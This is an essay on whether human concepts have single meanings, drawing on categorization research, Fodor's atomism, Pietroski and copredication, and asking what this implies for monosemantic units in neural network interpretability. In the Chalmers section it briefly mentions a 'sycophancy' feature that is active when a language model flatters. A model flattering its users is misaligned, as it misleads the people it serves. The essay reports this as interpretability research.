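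Smith and Minda concluded that people behave more as the prototype theory predicts early in training and more as the exemplar theory predicts later. The worked example suggests that the exemplar theory could partly explain this shift on its own. If each mismatch only halves similarity, the exemplar rule gives 111101 a probability of 0.42 of belonging to A, which favours the wrong category. Someone who remembered individual words throughout, but needed practice to tell similar ones apart, would therefore also make errors at first and then learn to avoid them. Confident early mistakes would still favour the prototype rule, because no mismatch value brings the exemplar rule's probability below about 0.39.

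Averages can also hide differences between learners. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) tracked individual learners and found that they differed in how they applied what they had learned to new items. Hampton reports research in which some learners looked for a rule, some memorised examples and some never learned the categories.

A 1978 experiment by Medin and Schaffer, which MacLellan and colleagues also describe, distinguishes the theories more clearly and favours the exemplar theory. Items had four features, and the prototype of category A was 1111. The item 1110 shares three features with the prototype and 1010 shares only two, so a prototype theory predicts that 1110 should be easier to classify. People were more accurate on 1010, as the exemplar theory predicts. That item differs by one feature from two other members of A and by at least two from every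 member of B, whereas 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and two members of B.

MacLellan and colleagues think one system could produce both patterns. Their program sorts examples into a tree, with individual examples at the tips and summaries of larger groups further up, and uses several levels to make a prediction. Like people, it got Smith and Minda's exceptions wrong at first and right later. But the timing depended on a setting the researchers chose by hand, and with low values the program got the exceptions right from the first stage. The program shows that people need not have switched from one kind of concept to another, but it doesn't show that they use such a tree.

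Which account is right makes little difference to the question of single meanings. The learners were trying to master the same category throughout. If they did represent it in two ways, they changed how they stored category A without changing how many things "A" meant.

### Bookends and other borderline cases

People often judge category membership inconsistently, which they should not do if concepts have sharp definitions. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked in two separate sessions whether the first thing belonged to the second category. The students agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their minds from one session to the next. McCloskey and Glucksberg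 concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

There also seems to be no clear boundary between the doubtful cases and the clear ones. Hampton and colleagues asked some people only whether an item was clearly a member of a category or clearly not. A sharp boundary around the doubtful cases should have made these answers more consistent than a plain yes or no, but they were equally inconsistent. The same change in the question did make people more consistent about statements of general knowledge, so the method could detect an improvement.

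People also combine categories in ways that definitions would not allow. Hampton found that people agree that a chair is furniture and that a child's car seat is a chair, but not that a car seat is furniture. In another study, 54% of people said that a lift is a vehicle, while 82% of a different group said that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. If "vehicle" had a fixed boundary, every machine that is also a vehicle would fall within it, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Judgements of similarity explain the result more easily, since mentioning machines draws attention to features that lifts and vehicles share.

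All of this is good evidence that many human concepts have vague boundaries, but a concept with a vague boundary can still have a single meaning. Someone who can't decide whether bookends are furniture need not be choosing between two meanings of "furniture", just as people can disagree about who is tall without meaning different things by "tall". The objection to the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to both cats and cars, not that the boundary between them is vague.

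### Do two people share a concept of a finch?

People can also disagree about ordinary cases. Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), asked 1,799 people to compare animals or American politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and judged which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. Everyone answered 36 of these comparisons, each of them twice.

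People gave the same answer both times on 88% of the comparisons, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time, which is chance level. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar answers. The model uses few groups unless the answers support more, and it allows for the inconsistency of individuals. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many groups they had missed, the team used a method from ecology for estimating the number of unseen species. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population.

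In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finch is smart, and the numbers were similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. People were largely unaware of such differences. Those in the first experiment typically expected about two thirds of others to share their answer, even when hardly anyone did.

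If "finch" has thirty meanings, as a critic could conclude, they are spread across many people. Individuals were highly consistent, which suggests that each person has one fairly stable way of thinking about finches. This fits well with the view that each person's concept has a single meaning, but doesn't prove it. The statistical model placed each person in just one group for each word, so it could not have detected someone with two concepts of a finch. People also answered both times within one experiment, which is an easier test of stability than McCloskey and Glucksberg's separate sessions.

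Some of these differences are also probably not differences in meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept, a mental representation that refers to something, from its associated conceptions, the information a person has stored about that thing. Two people may both think of seals and pick out the same animals, even if only one of them finds seals graceful. Marti and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people who disagree about whether a politician is "interesting" may have the same idea of the politician but different ideas of what makes someone interesting.

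The equivalent in AI would be two networks that do the same task with different units. The difference would inconvenience researchers who hope to reuse their labels, but it wouldn't make any unit in either network polysemantic.

### Is there such a thing as a concept?

Psychologists who disagree about prototypes and exemplars may not be talking about the same thing. Medin and Rips remark in *Concepts and Categories* that beyond a few basic points "the concept CONCEPT is up for grabs". Machery argues in *Doing without Concepts* (2009) that psychologists should drop the term "concept" and study each type of representation separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that if concepts were a real kind of thing, they would have important properties in common that scientists could discover. But prototypes, theories and the other proposed structures are, he says,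 too different from one another to share such properties.

There is good evidence that people use more than one type of mental representation. Someone who glances at an animal may judge it by its appearance, as a prototype theory predicts. But if a surgeon makes a dog look exactly like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. They seem to rely on a simple biological theory that an animal's kind depends on something inside it. Comparing the animal with a typical dog or with remembered dogs would not give this answer.

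Hampton agrees that concepts are diverse but would keep the term "concept". Hampton argues that the varieties are not exclusive and that a single concept can move between them. It may start as a cluster of one person's experiences, become a prototype that a community shares, and later gain a scientific definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also keeps the term, but only for the representation that refers to cats, for example, and not for the various kinds of information about cats that the representation makes available. This is close to the view that thought uses unstructured symbols with one meaning each.

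Machery's argument helps critics of monosemantic units less than it may seem to. It is about the word "concept" as psychologists use it, which he argues covers several kinds of representation. Each representation could still have one meaning. A person might have both a prototype and a theory of cats, and both would be about cats.

Some philosophers hold that a person has several cat concepts, one for each type of structure. Others have replied that these are better understood as different senses of a single concept, much as "book" can refer to a physical object or to its contents. This second view would help the critics more, because it would make the concept of a cat itself polysemous. The senses might not even cover the same animals, since a prototype could exclude a very unusual cat that a biological theory would include. Still, the senses would differ over unusual cats, and none of them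 would include the front of a car.

### Four different faults

The objection from human concepts tends to merge four faults. A concept can have no definition, it can have fuzzy edges, it can vary from person to person, and it can have several meanings. Each can occur without the others:

- **No definition.** A person could put every new thing in the same category as the most similar thing they remember. As Ramscar and Hahn point out, this simple version of the exemplar theory produces sharp boundaries, although nobody has laid down conditions that every member must meet.
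- **Fuzzy edges.** "Bachelor" has a definition, but no exact moment at which a boy becomes a man.
- **Variation between people.** One person may count people as adults from 18 and another from 21, and both may apply their own rule without hesitation.
- **Several meanings.** "Odd" can mean strange or not divisible by two, and the mathematical sense is as precise as a definition can be.

Researchers mean only the last fault when they call a unit polysemantic. A unit that fired for games of every kind would have no definition, and one that fired weakly for bookends and strongly for chairs would have a fuzzy boundary, but researchers could label these units "games" and "furniture" without misleading anyone. The human evidence does count against some ways of testing units. If a test requires a unit to fire for all furniture and nothing else, someone has to decide whether bookends are furniture,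 and no unit can match everyone's decision.

The experiments on categories provide strong evidence of the first three faults but almost none of the fourth, partly because their designers weren't looking for it. Rosch and Mervis included tomatoes among both the fruits and the vegetables. A tomato could be a borderline case, like bookends, but a person may be quite sure that it is a fruit in botany and a vegetable in cooking. If so, "fruit" has two senses, and only one of them clearly applies to tomatoes. The US Supreme Court chose the everyday sense in 1893 when it ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. Rosch and Mervis's weapons also included "words", which are weapons only in a figurative sense, and including them makes it harder to find anything common to all 20 items. Someone who answers "yes" in one session and "no" in the next might be unsure where a single meaning ends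 or might have had a different meaning in mind each time, and the answers don't show which.

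## The view that thought uses symbols with one meaning each

The experiments on categories leave open whether a human concept has one meaning or several. Some philosophers hold that it has exactly one. On their view, a word such as "bank" has several meanings, but people think with a separate mental symbol for each meaning and understand the word by choosing the right symbol. If they are right, human concepts meet the standard that researchers set for network units, even though words do not.

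### Fodor's atoms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of a mental language in about 1323, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On this theory, a belief is a kind of sentence in the head, made of symbols that philosophers write in capitals. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, these beliefs can together cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben, because her mind can rearrange DAVE, TALLER and BEN much as a computer rearranges strings.

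Fodor later argued that the symbols behind most single words have no parts, a view known as conceptual atomism. On this view, the symbol BIRD contains no definition or set of typical features. Its meaning is what it refers to, and it refers to birds because of a causal or historical link to them.

The model for this is Saul Kripke's account of proper names. Suppose all that someone believes about Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, and suppose that a man called Schmitt really discovered it and Gödel stole the work. If "Gödel" meant "the discoverer of incompleteness", this person would have been talking about Schmitt all along. That seems wrong. The person was talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is some dispute over whether everyone shares this intuition.)

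Atomists can accept everything that Rosch and Mervis found about typical fruit and furniture, because they treat a prototype as knowledge attached to a symbol and not as the symbol's meaning. In *Concepts*, a chapter in a guide to the philosophy of mind, Margolis and Laurence (2003) give several reasons for keeping the two apart. The typical grandmother has grey hair, wrinkles and glasses, but Tina Turner was a grandmother who did not fit that description, and the disguised Robin Williams in *Mrs. Doubtfire* fits it without being a grandmother. People can also be badly wrong about a thing and still think about it. Someone who believed that the plague was a punishment from God was thinking of the same disease as a modern bacteriologist, since otherwise the two could not disagree about its cause.

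Prototypes also combine badly. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. If meanings were prototypes, it is hard to see how anyone could work out the meaning of "pet fish" from its parts. If PET and FISH are atoms, their combination refers to anything that is both a pet and a fish. Hampton, among others, has defended prototypes against this argument.

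If the atomists are right, the concept FURNITURE has one meaning, and most of the fuzziness psychologists have measured is in what people know about furniture. This would also explain why 3 can seem a better example of an odd number than 447, even though "odd number" has an exact meaning.

### What makes DOG mean dogs

Atomists have to explain the link between a symbol and the world. The simplest proposal is that a symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. But a fox glimpsed on a dark night can also make someone think DOG, which would give DOG the unwanted meaning "dog, or fox in the dark". Margolis and Laurence describe three ways to fix this. DOG might stand for whatever would cause it in ideal conditions, such as good light, or for what it has the function of detecting. Or it might stand for the cause that the other causes depend on, since foxes trigger DOG only because dogs do, and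 not the other way round.

Researchers who label a network unit by what activates it are using the simplest proposal, so they have the same problem. The repairs suggest that cars are part of what the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars stands for, and that its response to them is not a mistake like a person taking a fox for a dog. The neuron would presumably still fire for car fronts in better light, and there is no obvious reason to think that it responds to cars only because it responds to cats.

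An atomist could still say that the neuron has one meaning, "cat or car front", unless something rules out such combined meanings. A theory of what links symbols to things does not determine what counts as one thing, so atomism does little to answer the charge that the demand for monosemantic units is undefined.

Margolis and Laurence find a version of atomism in the philosopher Paul Churchland's theory of representation in neural networks. Churchland wanted to explain what a network's internal states represent in terms of their positions relative to one another. One of his networks used photographs of faces to tell families apart. Relative positions alone could not show that a state represented a family or a face rather than something else, so Churchland added reliable causal links to the environment. Margolis and Laurence argue that these links then determine what each state represents,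 regardless of its position relative to the others.

They also discuss three objections to atomism itself:

- **Symbols without parts seem to explain nothing.** A prototype explains why people recognise a robin as a bird faster than a chicken, while a bare tag does not. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is that each concept has an atomic core linked to a prototype, a theory and other knowledge. The core fixes what the concept refers to, and the attached knowledge explains how people use it.
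- **They seem impossible to learn.** Fodor thought that people could learn a concept only by assembling it from simpler ones. Atoms cannot be assembled, so he concluded that even CARBURETOR is innate. Margolis and Laurence reject this. They think that what people learn about a thing can set up the link between the symbol and the thing without becoming part of the symbol's meaning.
- **They seem too coarse.** If meaning is only what a symbol refers to, WATER and H₂O have the same meaning, though a person can have one concept without the other. Atomists can reply that H₂O is a compound that contains HYDROGEN. They have more trouble with BUYING and SELLING, since every purchase is also a sale.

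The last objection concerns two symbols that share a meaning, which is the reverse of polysemanticity. It is awkward for Fodor, but it is not evidence that any one symbol has two meanings.

### Can a thought be ambiguous?

Fodor also argued that thought differs from English because English is ambiguous and thought cannot be. Dupre (2020), in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, illustrates the argument with a report that a government sanctioned a dictator's behaviour. The government might have approved of the behaviour or punished it. The sentence does not determine which, but a person who thinks the corresponding thought supposedly has to mean one or the other. Applied to "bank", the argument goes roughly like this:

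1. Someone who hears "bank" takes it to mean either a lender or a riverside, and reasons differently in the two cases.
2. Mental processes respond to the form of symbols and have no other access to their meanings.
3. The difference in reasoning must therefore come from a difference in symbols.
4. So thought has one symbol for lenders and another for riversides.

The second step matters because a mind with a single symbol BANK for both meanings would draw false conclusions if it reasoned only from the form of its symbols. If it believed that banks lend money and that the strip of mud beside the river is a bank, it would conclude that the mud lends money. People do not reason like this, so they must keep the two meanings apart somehow.

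Dupre does not think ambiguity separates thought from language. According to most theories of how the mind stores words, "bank" is two entries that sound the same, so the sentence in the speaker's head is unambiguous and only its pronunciation is ambiguous. Similarly, "She put the keys in the basket on the floor" is one string of words with two possible grammatical structures. If Dupre is right, critics of the demand for monosemantic units should not use homonyms as examples, because even a person's internal vocabulary has a separate item for each meaning of "bank".

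But the argument shows only that something in the thinker's head determines which bank is meant, and that need not be one symbol. A symbol shared by both meanings could determine it together with whatever else is active at the time, as long as mental processes respond to the combination. Polysemantic neurons in a network can work like this, since several of them together may distinguish cats from cars when none can do so alone. Fodor needs the further assumption that thought is built from separate word-like parts to infer that each symbol is unambiguous from the fact that the whole thought is.

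The argument also assumes that people take a word in only one sense each time they encounter it. That is plausible for "bank" but much less plausible for words whose senses are related.

### Lunch was delicious but took a long time

Liu gives this sentence as an example of copredication, in which one use of a noun takes two descriptions that seem to require different senses. Food can be delicious and an event can take a long time, but the word "lunch" occurs only once. Likewise, a book can be interesting because of its text and weigh two kilos because of its paper. The linguist Noam Chomsky's example is London, which can be unhappy, ugly and polluted, and which people could in principle destroy and rebuild a hundred miles away as the same city. No single thing seems to fit all of these descriptions.

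This is a problem for the common view that a noun picks out the objects in the world that make a sentence true or false. Collins examines this view in *The Copredication Argument*. Atomists have the same problem because they identify a symbol's meaning with what it refers to.

If a person has one symbol for each word, then in "Lunch was delicious but lasted two hours", LUNCH has to refer to something that people can both eat and sit through. If the person has one symbol for each sense, LUNCH-FOOD and LUNCH-EVENT, either choice makes half the sentence nonsense. The listener could use both symbols, but then understanding a word would no longer be a matter of choosing one. It would also be unclear why people can't use both symbols for "The chicken is chirpy and delicious", which sounds like a bad joke.

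In *Copredication as Illusion*, Collins (2023) sorts the responses into three camps. Some philosophers think the problem is misconceived and the standard view needs no change. Others keep the idea that sentences describe the world but let one word contribute several referents. A third camp, which includes Quilty-Dunn and Pietroski, wants a different theory of meaning.

An atomist would probably do best to join the first camp. Liu reports that Liebesman and Magidor argue that "book" has only one sense in the sentence about the book that weighs two kilos, and that properties are more flexible than people assume. If a text can weigh two kilos, perhaps through its printed copies, one symbol with one referent is enough. Other philosophers suggest that "book" refers to a composite of text and paper, but they then have to explain how to count these composites.

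According to Liu, Collins thinks that sentences like the one about lunch are as defective as the one about the chicken, and that people just fail to notice. This doesn't explain why they fail to notice. A rival proposal is that some senses are so closely associated that using one keeps the others active. But "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" sounds fine and "The school caught fire when visiting the museum" sounds odd, though both seem to combine the building with the people in it, so association between senses cannot fully explain which combinations sound acceptable.

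### Quilty-Dunn's pointers

In *Polysemy and thought*, Quilty-Dunn (2021) accepts that polysemy refutes Fodor's version of atomism, and adds that Fodor never explained how concepts function in thinking. Quilty-Dunn still treats concepts as atoms, but proposes that each is a "generative pointer", an unstructured symbol that points to a place in memory where the mind stores useful information. For "lunch", that information would presumably cover both the food and the occasion, and the mind could use it to produce whichever sense the sentence requires.

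This makes copredication less puzzling, because one symbol can lead to both senses. It also fits experiments suggesting that people store a word's related senses together.

The repair makes it harder to claim that human thought is monosemantic. Quilty-Dunn allows a thought to contain an ambiguity that the thinker has not resolved. The pointer LUNCH then gives access to two senses, and only the more specific ideas it helps generate have one each. A network unit that worked the same way might respond both to descriptions of dishes and to remarks about how long a meal lasted. If human concepts are like this, a researcher who rejects such a unit as polysemantic is applying a standard that human concepts don't meet.

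The theory offers no similar defense of the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Liu connects Quilty-Dunn with an account of word storage in which unrelated meanings have separate entries in the mind, so the two meanings of "bank" would not share a pointer.

### Pietroski's recipes

In *One Word, Many Concepts*, Pietroski (2023) argues that a single word can give access to several concepts. He treats concepts as mental symbols, much as Fodor did, but he doesn't think a word stands for any one of them. He takes a word's meaning to be an instruction to go to a certain address in memory and fetch one of the concepts kept there. The address for "window" may hold one concept of a kind of hole in a wall and another of the framed glass that fills it. The meaning of "window in a corner" is a longer instruction, to fetch a window concept and join it to one built from "in a corner". Pietroski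 and Icard, in *Simple Concepts and Meanings*, develop a formal account of how simple concepts might combine in this way.

Pietroski compares a word's meaning to the recipe for a Negroni, which requires equal parts of Campari, gin and red vermouth but does not specify which gin. Two bartenders can follow it correctly and serve different drinks, and the recipe stays the same when a bar stocks a new gin. Similarly, a speaker may pick up a new concept of democracy from an uncle, use the word "democracy" for it during their conversation and then drop the concept, without any change in the word's meaning.

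Pietroski argues that "window" is one word that gives access to at least two concepts, rather than two words that sound alike, as with "bank". His evidence is sentences like "The window they cut in the wall was nicer than the one they installed", where the first window is a hole and the second is a pane. The pronoun "one" has to refer back to the same word, so both meanings must belong to a single word "window". By contrast, nobody can understand "The bank we swam to was wetter than the one where the teller worked" as comparing a riverside with a lender.

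Pietroski's main example is about a case in which the speaker does not choose between them. Click and Clack cut a hole in a cottage wall, fit a framed pane into it, and then disagree about whether the hole or the pane was nicer. Their friends don't know who preferred which, but they always side with Click. They can therefore say, "The window that Click preferred was nicer than the one that Clack preferred." Their statement rules out two of the four possibilities:

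| | The hole was nicer | The pane was nicer |
|---|---|---|
| Click preferred the hole | Left open | Ruled out |
| Click preferred the pane | Ruled out | Left open |

The friends have made a definite claim without using "window" to mean either a hole or a pane. Pietroski concludes that the sentence does not express any particular thought on this occasion. The friends are endorsing a recipe, and they commit themselves only to its giving an acceptable result whichever option Click preferred.

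An imaginary bar shows how that can convey information. The bar may stock any of two gins and two vermouths, but the first gin is bad with the first vermouth and the second gin is bad with the second. A robot chooses the bottles at random. The speaker knows what is in stock, recommends a cocktail only if no available version is bad, and says "You can have a Martini." The listener can infer that if the bar has the first gin, it has the second vermouth and not the first, even if the speaker has no particular drink in mind.

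A critic could reply that the friends use one broad concept that covers both holes and panes, as "dog" covers poodles and terriers. Pietroski doubts this because people don't count that way. If the pane is lying on the floor near the hole, it seems wrong to say that there are two windows in the room. Similarly, someone carrying one volume that contains two Jane Austen novels is not carrying three books. Pietroski admits that this evidence is not decisive by itself, and that a speaker might form a broad window concept. If the friends had one, their sentence would express an ordinary thought, and the example would be much weaker.

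The example refutes the assumption that people always settle on one sense of a word, unless they have such a broad concept. But it doesn't show that a symbol of thought can be ambiguous. The friends believe that Click was right, whatever he preferred, and that belief is clear. Pietroski says only that this belief is not what their sentence means. So the sentence can lack a settled sense even if each symbol in the friends' minds has a single meaning.

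Pietroski and Quilty-Dunn differ here. Pietroski finds it misleading to say that "window" corresponds to a single concept if the pointer leads to a family of mental symbols. Part of the dispute is over which item to call a "concept". Pietroski suggests a more substantial test of whether the retrieved representations are concepts in their own right. They seem to be if a person can use them to think systematically without the word.

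Pietroski's theory provides the more direct reply to critics of monosemantic units. If "window" gives access to one symbol for holes and another for panes, the human counterpart of a monosemantic unit is the symbol, not the word, and critics who point to the many senses of English words have compared network units with the wrong thing. Fodor's view allows the same reply if it can account for copredication. The reply does not fit Quilty-Dunn's pointers, because the counterpart would have to be something more specific that a pointer helps to produce.

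Even on Pietroski's theory, the symbols may be vague, and there is no fixed list of them. A typical cup of tea contains a higher percentage of H₂O than many samples of tap water, but people call only the tap water "water". Pietroski infers that people have some concept of water that is not a concept of H₂O, and such a concept could well have unclear boundaries. People also keep adding concepts to a word's address, so anyone who hoped to list every unit in such a system would have to keep updating the list.

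### Looking for the symbols

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as physical things in the thinker's brain. If that is right, scientists should in principle be able to find them, but no experiment has directly isolated a mental symbol with a single meaning. Fodor argued indirectly in 1975 that a mental language probably existed, because the best scientific theories of the mind needed one. Its defenders still argue this way, saying that a mental language explains how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts and how reasoning can be both rational and a physical process in the brain.

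The experiments that bear on atomism have mostly failed to find evidence that concepts are built from definitions. If CONVINCE were built from CAUSE and BELIEVE, as some definitions have it, people should find it harder to process than BELIEVE alone. Margolis and Laurence wrote in a 2003 chapter that they knew of no laboratory study showing this. The lack of such evidence counts against definitions, but it doesn't favor atomism over prototype theory, which also does without them. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* (2020) examines three arguments for atomism and finds that the evidence fits structured concepts equally well.

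Behaviour also can't show whether people have a separate symbol for each meaning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people may sensibly say a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, even when they know from its code that nothing inside it represents that rule. Likewise, a person who uses "window" flawlessly might have no separate symbols for the hole and the pane. The most promising physical candidates for such symbols are concept cells, human neurons that respond to both pictures and the name of a particular person or place. But a cell's response to a person does not yet show that it is the symbol someone uses to think about that person.

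## The view that network units and human concepts are not comparable

Atomists answer the critics by arguing that human concepts do have single meanings. Another reply is that even if human concepts are as untidy as the critics claim, this doesn't tell us what to expect of network units. People may fail one test and polysemantic neurons another, or concepts and units may be too different for any shared test to make sense.

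### Lipstick and wild boars

Researchers have found other neurons like the one for cats and cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some found in 2024 in ResNet50, another network that classifies images. One fires for lipstick and wild boars, another for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and a third for hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

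English has few words like that. The closest are homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated. Hoffman and Woollams (2015), in *Opposing Effects of Semantic Diversity in Lexical and Semantic Relatedness Decisions*, put homonyms at only 7% of English words. *A Lexicon for Underspecified Semantic Tagging*, which describes a dictionary of nouns for computers, counts 1,637 homonyms among 37,793 noun stems, or about 4%. The other nouns can have any number of interpretations, all related in some way.

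The critics seem to have confused two tests. The neuron for lipstick and boars fails because the things it responds to are unrelated, and most human words pass that test. Even the few that fail may not count against human concepts, if Dupre is right that "bank" is two entries in the mind that happen to sound the same.

The difference between related and unrelated meanings also affects how fast people recognise words. In *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity*, Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000) timed people as they decided whether a string of letters was an English word. Some words had unrelated meanings with separate dictionary entries, like "bark", and some had many related senses, like "twist". People were faster on words with many senses and slower on words with several entries, though the slowing was too small to be reliable with written words. Both effects were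 statistically significant when other volunteers heard the words instead. Unrelated meanings probably compete with each other, which delays recognition. A critic who counts "twist" and "bark" together as words with several meanings is therefore combining two kinds of ambiguity that have opposite effects on recognition speed.

### Who decides what is related?

The argument from homonymy needs a way to tell related contents from unrelated ones, and people only partly agree on which are related. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) reports almost 6,000 ratings of how similar a word's meaning was in two contexts. As linguists would expect, polysemous uses were rated less similar than identical meanings but more similar than homonyms. But agreement among the raters was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Lexicographers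 also disagree, and *RAW-C* (2021), a collection of ambiguous English words, includes some that one dictionary treats as homonyms and another as polysemous.

A word's history can settle some disputes about whether its senses are related, since related senses usually go back to one source, but even this test is unreliable. *CONcreTEXT norms*, a set of ratings for Italian and English words, points out that a word's origin may be uncertain and that there is no rule for how far back to trace it. The things that activate a neuron have no shared origin, so we can only rely on a person's sense of what goes together. A person might link clock faces and combination locks because both are round dials with numbers. They might even link lipstick and pigs through the English saying about putting lipstick on a pig, although a network trained on photographs could hardly have learned it.

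The connection could also be real but hard for people to see. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, now argues that neurons that look polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. If so, some of the neurons that researchers cite as failures would meet the demand for a single meaning, and neurons would differ less from human words than they seem to.

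Relatedness may be a matter of degree, but a hen is clearly more closely related to roast chicken than lipstick is to a boar. The argument from homonymy therefore works against critics who use human polysemy to excuse neurons that respond to the least related things. It doesn't clearly settle how to judge intermediate cases, such as the neuron for erotic stories and cooking instructions.

### What a concept does and what a unit does

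A person who has the concept GAME can recognise a game, remember one, infer that somebody may win it and talk about it. A network unit is one part of a mechanism and may do none of these things by itself. Even if GAME has an untidy structure, the parts of a system that can think about games need not be untidy, just as a person's untidy handwriting doesn't imply untidy muscle fibres.

The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks which features could be concepts at all. The features come from Anthropic's 2024 study of a large language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Chalmers finds several kinds of thing among them:

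- **Concepts.** One unit responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplify it, the model talks obsessively about the bridge. Another seems to stand for Rwanda.
- **Dispositions.** The "sycophancy" unit is active when the model flatters. But people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so this unit may track how the model is behaving and not anything it represents.
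- **Propositions.** A unit for unsafe code may stand for a whole claim, that the code is unsafe.
- **Attitudes.** A unit could encode the model's uncertainty, which is an attitude to a claim and not part of its content.

Chalmers therefore prefers the neutral word "feature". The distinctions also matter for safety. If the concepts KILL and HUMANS are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents a war, it could be predicting one or aiming to bring one about. A complete list of perfectly monosemantic concept units would not distinguish these cases.

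Research on categories has no obvious bearing on a unit for sycophancy or uncertainty. A person's disposition to flatter is not polysemous just because the word "flatter" has several senses. A unit that tracks such a disposition can be monosemantic or polysemantic whether or not human concepts have single meanings.

It is harder to avoid comparing network units with human concepts when the units seem to stand for Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers accepts that sparse features correspond to one concept at a time, which makes them easier to analyse, but notes that other bridges can activate the Golden Gate unit. The evidence was also not independent, because Claude itself judged which units people could interpret, and it rated just under half of them interpretable.

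Chalmers describes two common answers to what makes something a concept of bridges, that it correlates with bridges and that it directs later processing and behaviour towards them. Researchers who amplify a unit and watch the output rely on the second. Correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, where much of the content seems to lie in the inferences people draw. This is a reason to doubt that one unit could carry a human concept of democracy on its own.

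Work on networks supports the idea that concepts and units don't match one to one. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that, in three models, combinations of autoencoder units matched human meanings substantially better than the best single unit did. One human concept may also involve separate mechanisms. Chalmers reports that when researchers edit what a language model has learned about a fact, the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) find different mechanisms behind similar meanings, and also similar mechanisms behind different meanings.

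But this argument creates a problem for researchers who want monosemantic units. They label units "Arabic" or "Golden Gate Bridge", which already compares the units with human concepts. If units and concepts are too different to compare, the labels are at best rough. If researchers instead say that a unit matches the concept of a bridge, they can't also dismiss the question of whether that concept has a single meaning.

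### Five tests and three examples

Whether people fail the test also depends on which test researchers mean. Of the five criteria in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, only the requirements of a single causal variable and no useful further splitting define monosemanticity. The others are either inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic or properties that make it easier for people to understand. A short description presumably makes a unit easier to understand, while coherent inputs look more like evidence that it is monosemantic.

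The usual scores mostly measure something other than the two defining criteria. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes one that uses a separate network to compare the pictures that activate a unit, and gives a high value if they are similar. Another depends on how much worse a program gets at classifying a concept when it loses access to a feature. These scores test coherent inputs and reliable detection. For descriptions, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* subtracts the accuracy of an uninformed guess about a unit's activation from the accuracy of a prediction that uses the description:

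lift = average score with the description − average score without it

The five criteria can also be applied to human concepts, with some licence. Suppose that a concept is active whenever a person thinks of something as falling under it, and that people have a single representation, CHICKEN, for both the bird and the meat. (If they have one for each, both pass easily.) The results are then roughly as follows:

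| Criterion | GAME | CHICKEN | Cat-and-car neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | Partly passes: chess is like draughts but not much like football | Doubtful: a hen and a roast are related but look different | Fails |
| Reliable detection | Passes, except at the edges | Passes as a detector of "chicken", fails as a detector of the bird | Fails for cats and for cars |
| Short description | Passes | Passes | Passes: "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts" |
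| Single causal role | Passes at a coarse level | Fails: only the bird can run away | Probably fails |
| No useful splitting | Depends on the question | Fails for most questions | Fails |

The neuron passes the description test because a list of three things is enough to describe it. GAME passes too, but only because English has the word "game". Without that word, describing the concept would take a long list or a vague phrase, as Wittgenstein's discussion of games shows.

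The detection test is less objective than it looks. Suppose one unit fires for 100 pictures of live chickens and 100 pictures of chicken dishes, while another fires for 100 cats and 100 car fronts. As a detector of the live bird, the chicken unit finds every case, but only half of its responses are correct. A common score called F1 combines the share of responses that are correct, P, with the share of cases found, R:

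F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The other unit gets exactly the same score when scored as a cat detector. If the researcher's list of labels includes "chicken" in its broad sense, the chicken unit's score rises to 1. No ordinary English label covers both cats and car fronts, so the other unit's score does not rise. The whole difference between the two scores therefore comes from the list of labels. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) similarly traces part of the apparent mixing of lenders and riversides to neurons that respond to the word form "bank". These neurons respond to a single thing if the list includes word forms.

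A program that compares pictures by their appearance might also give both units low coherence scores. It takes some knowledge of farming and cooking to see that the chicken pictures belong together.

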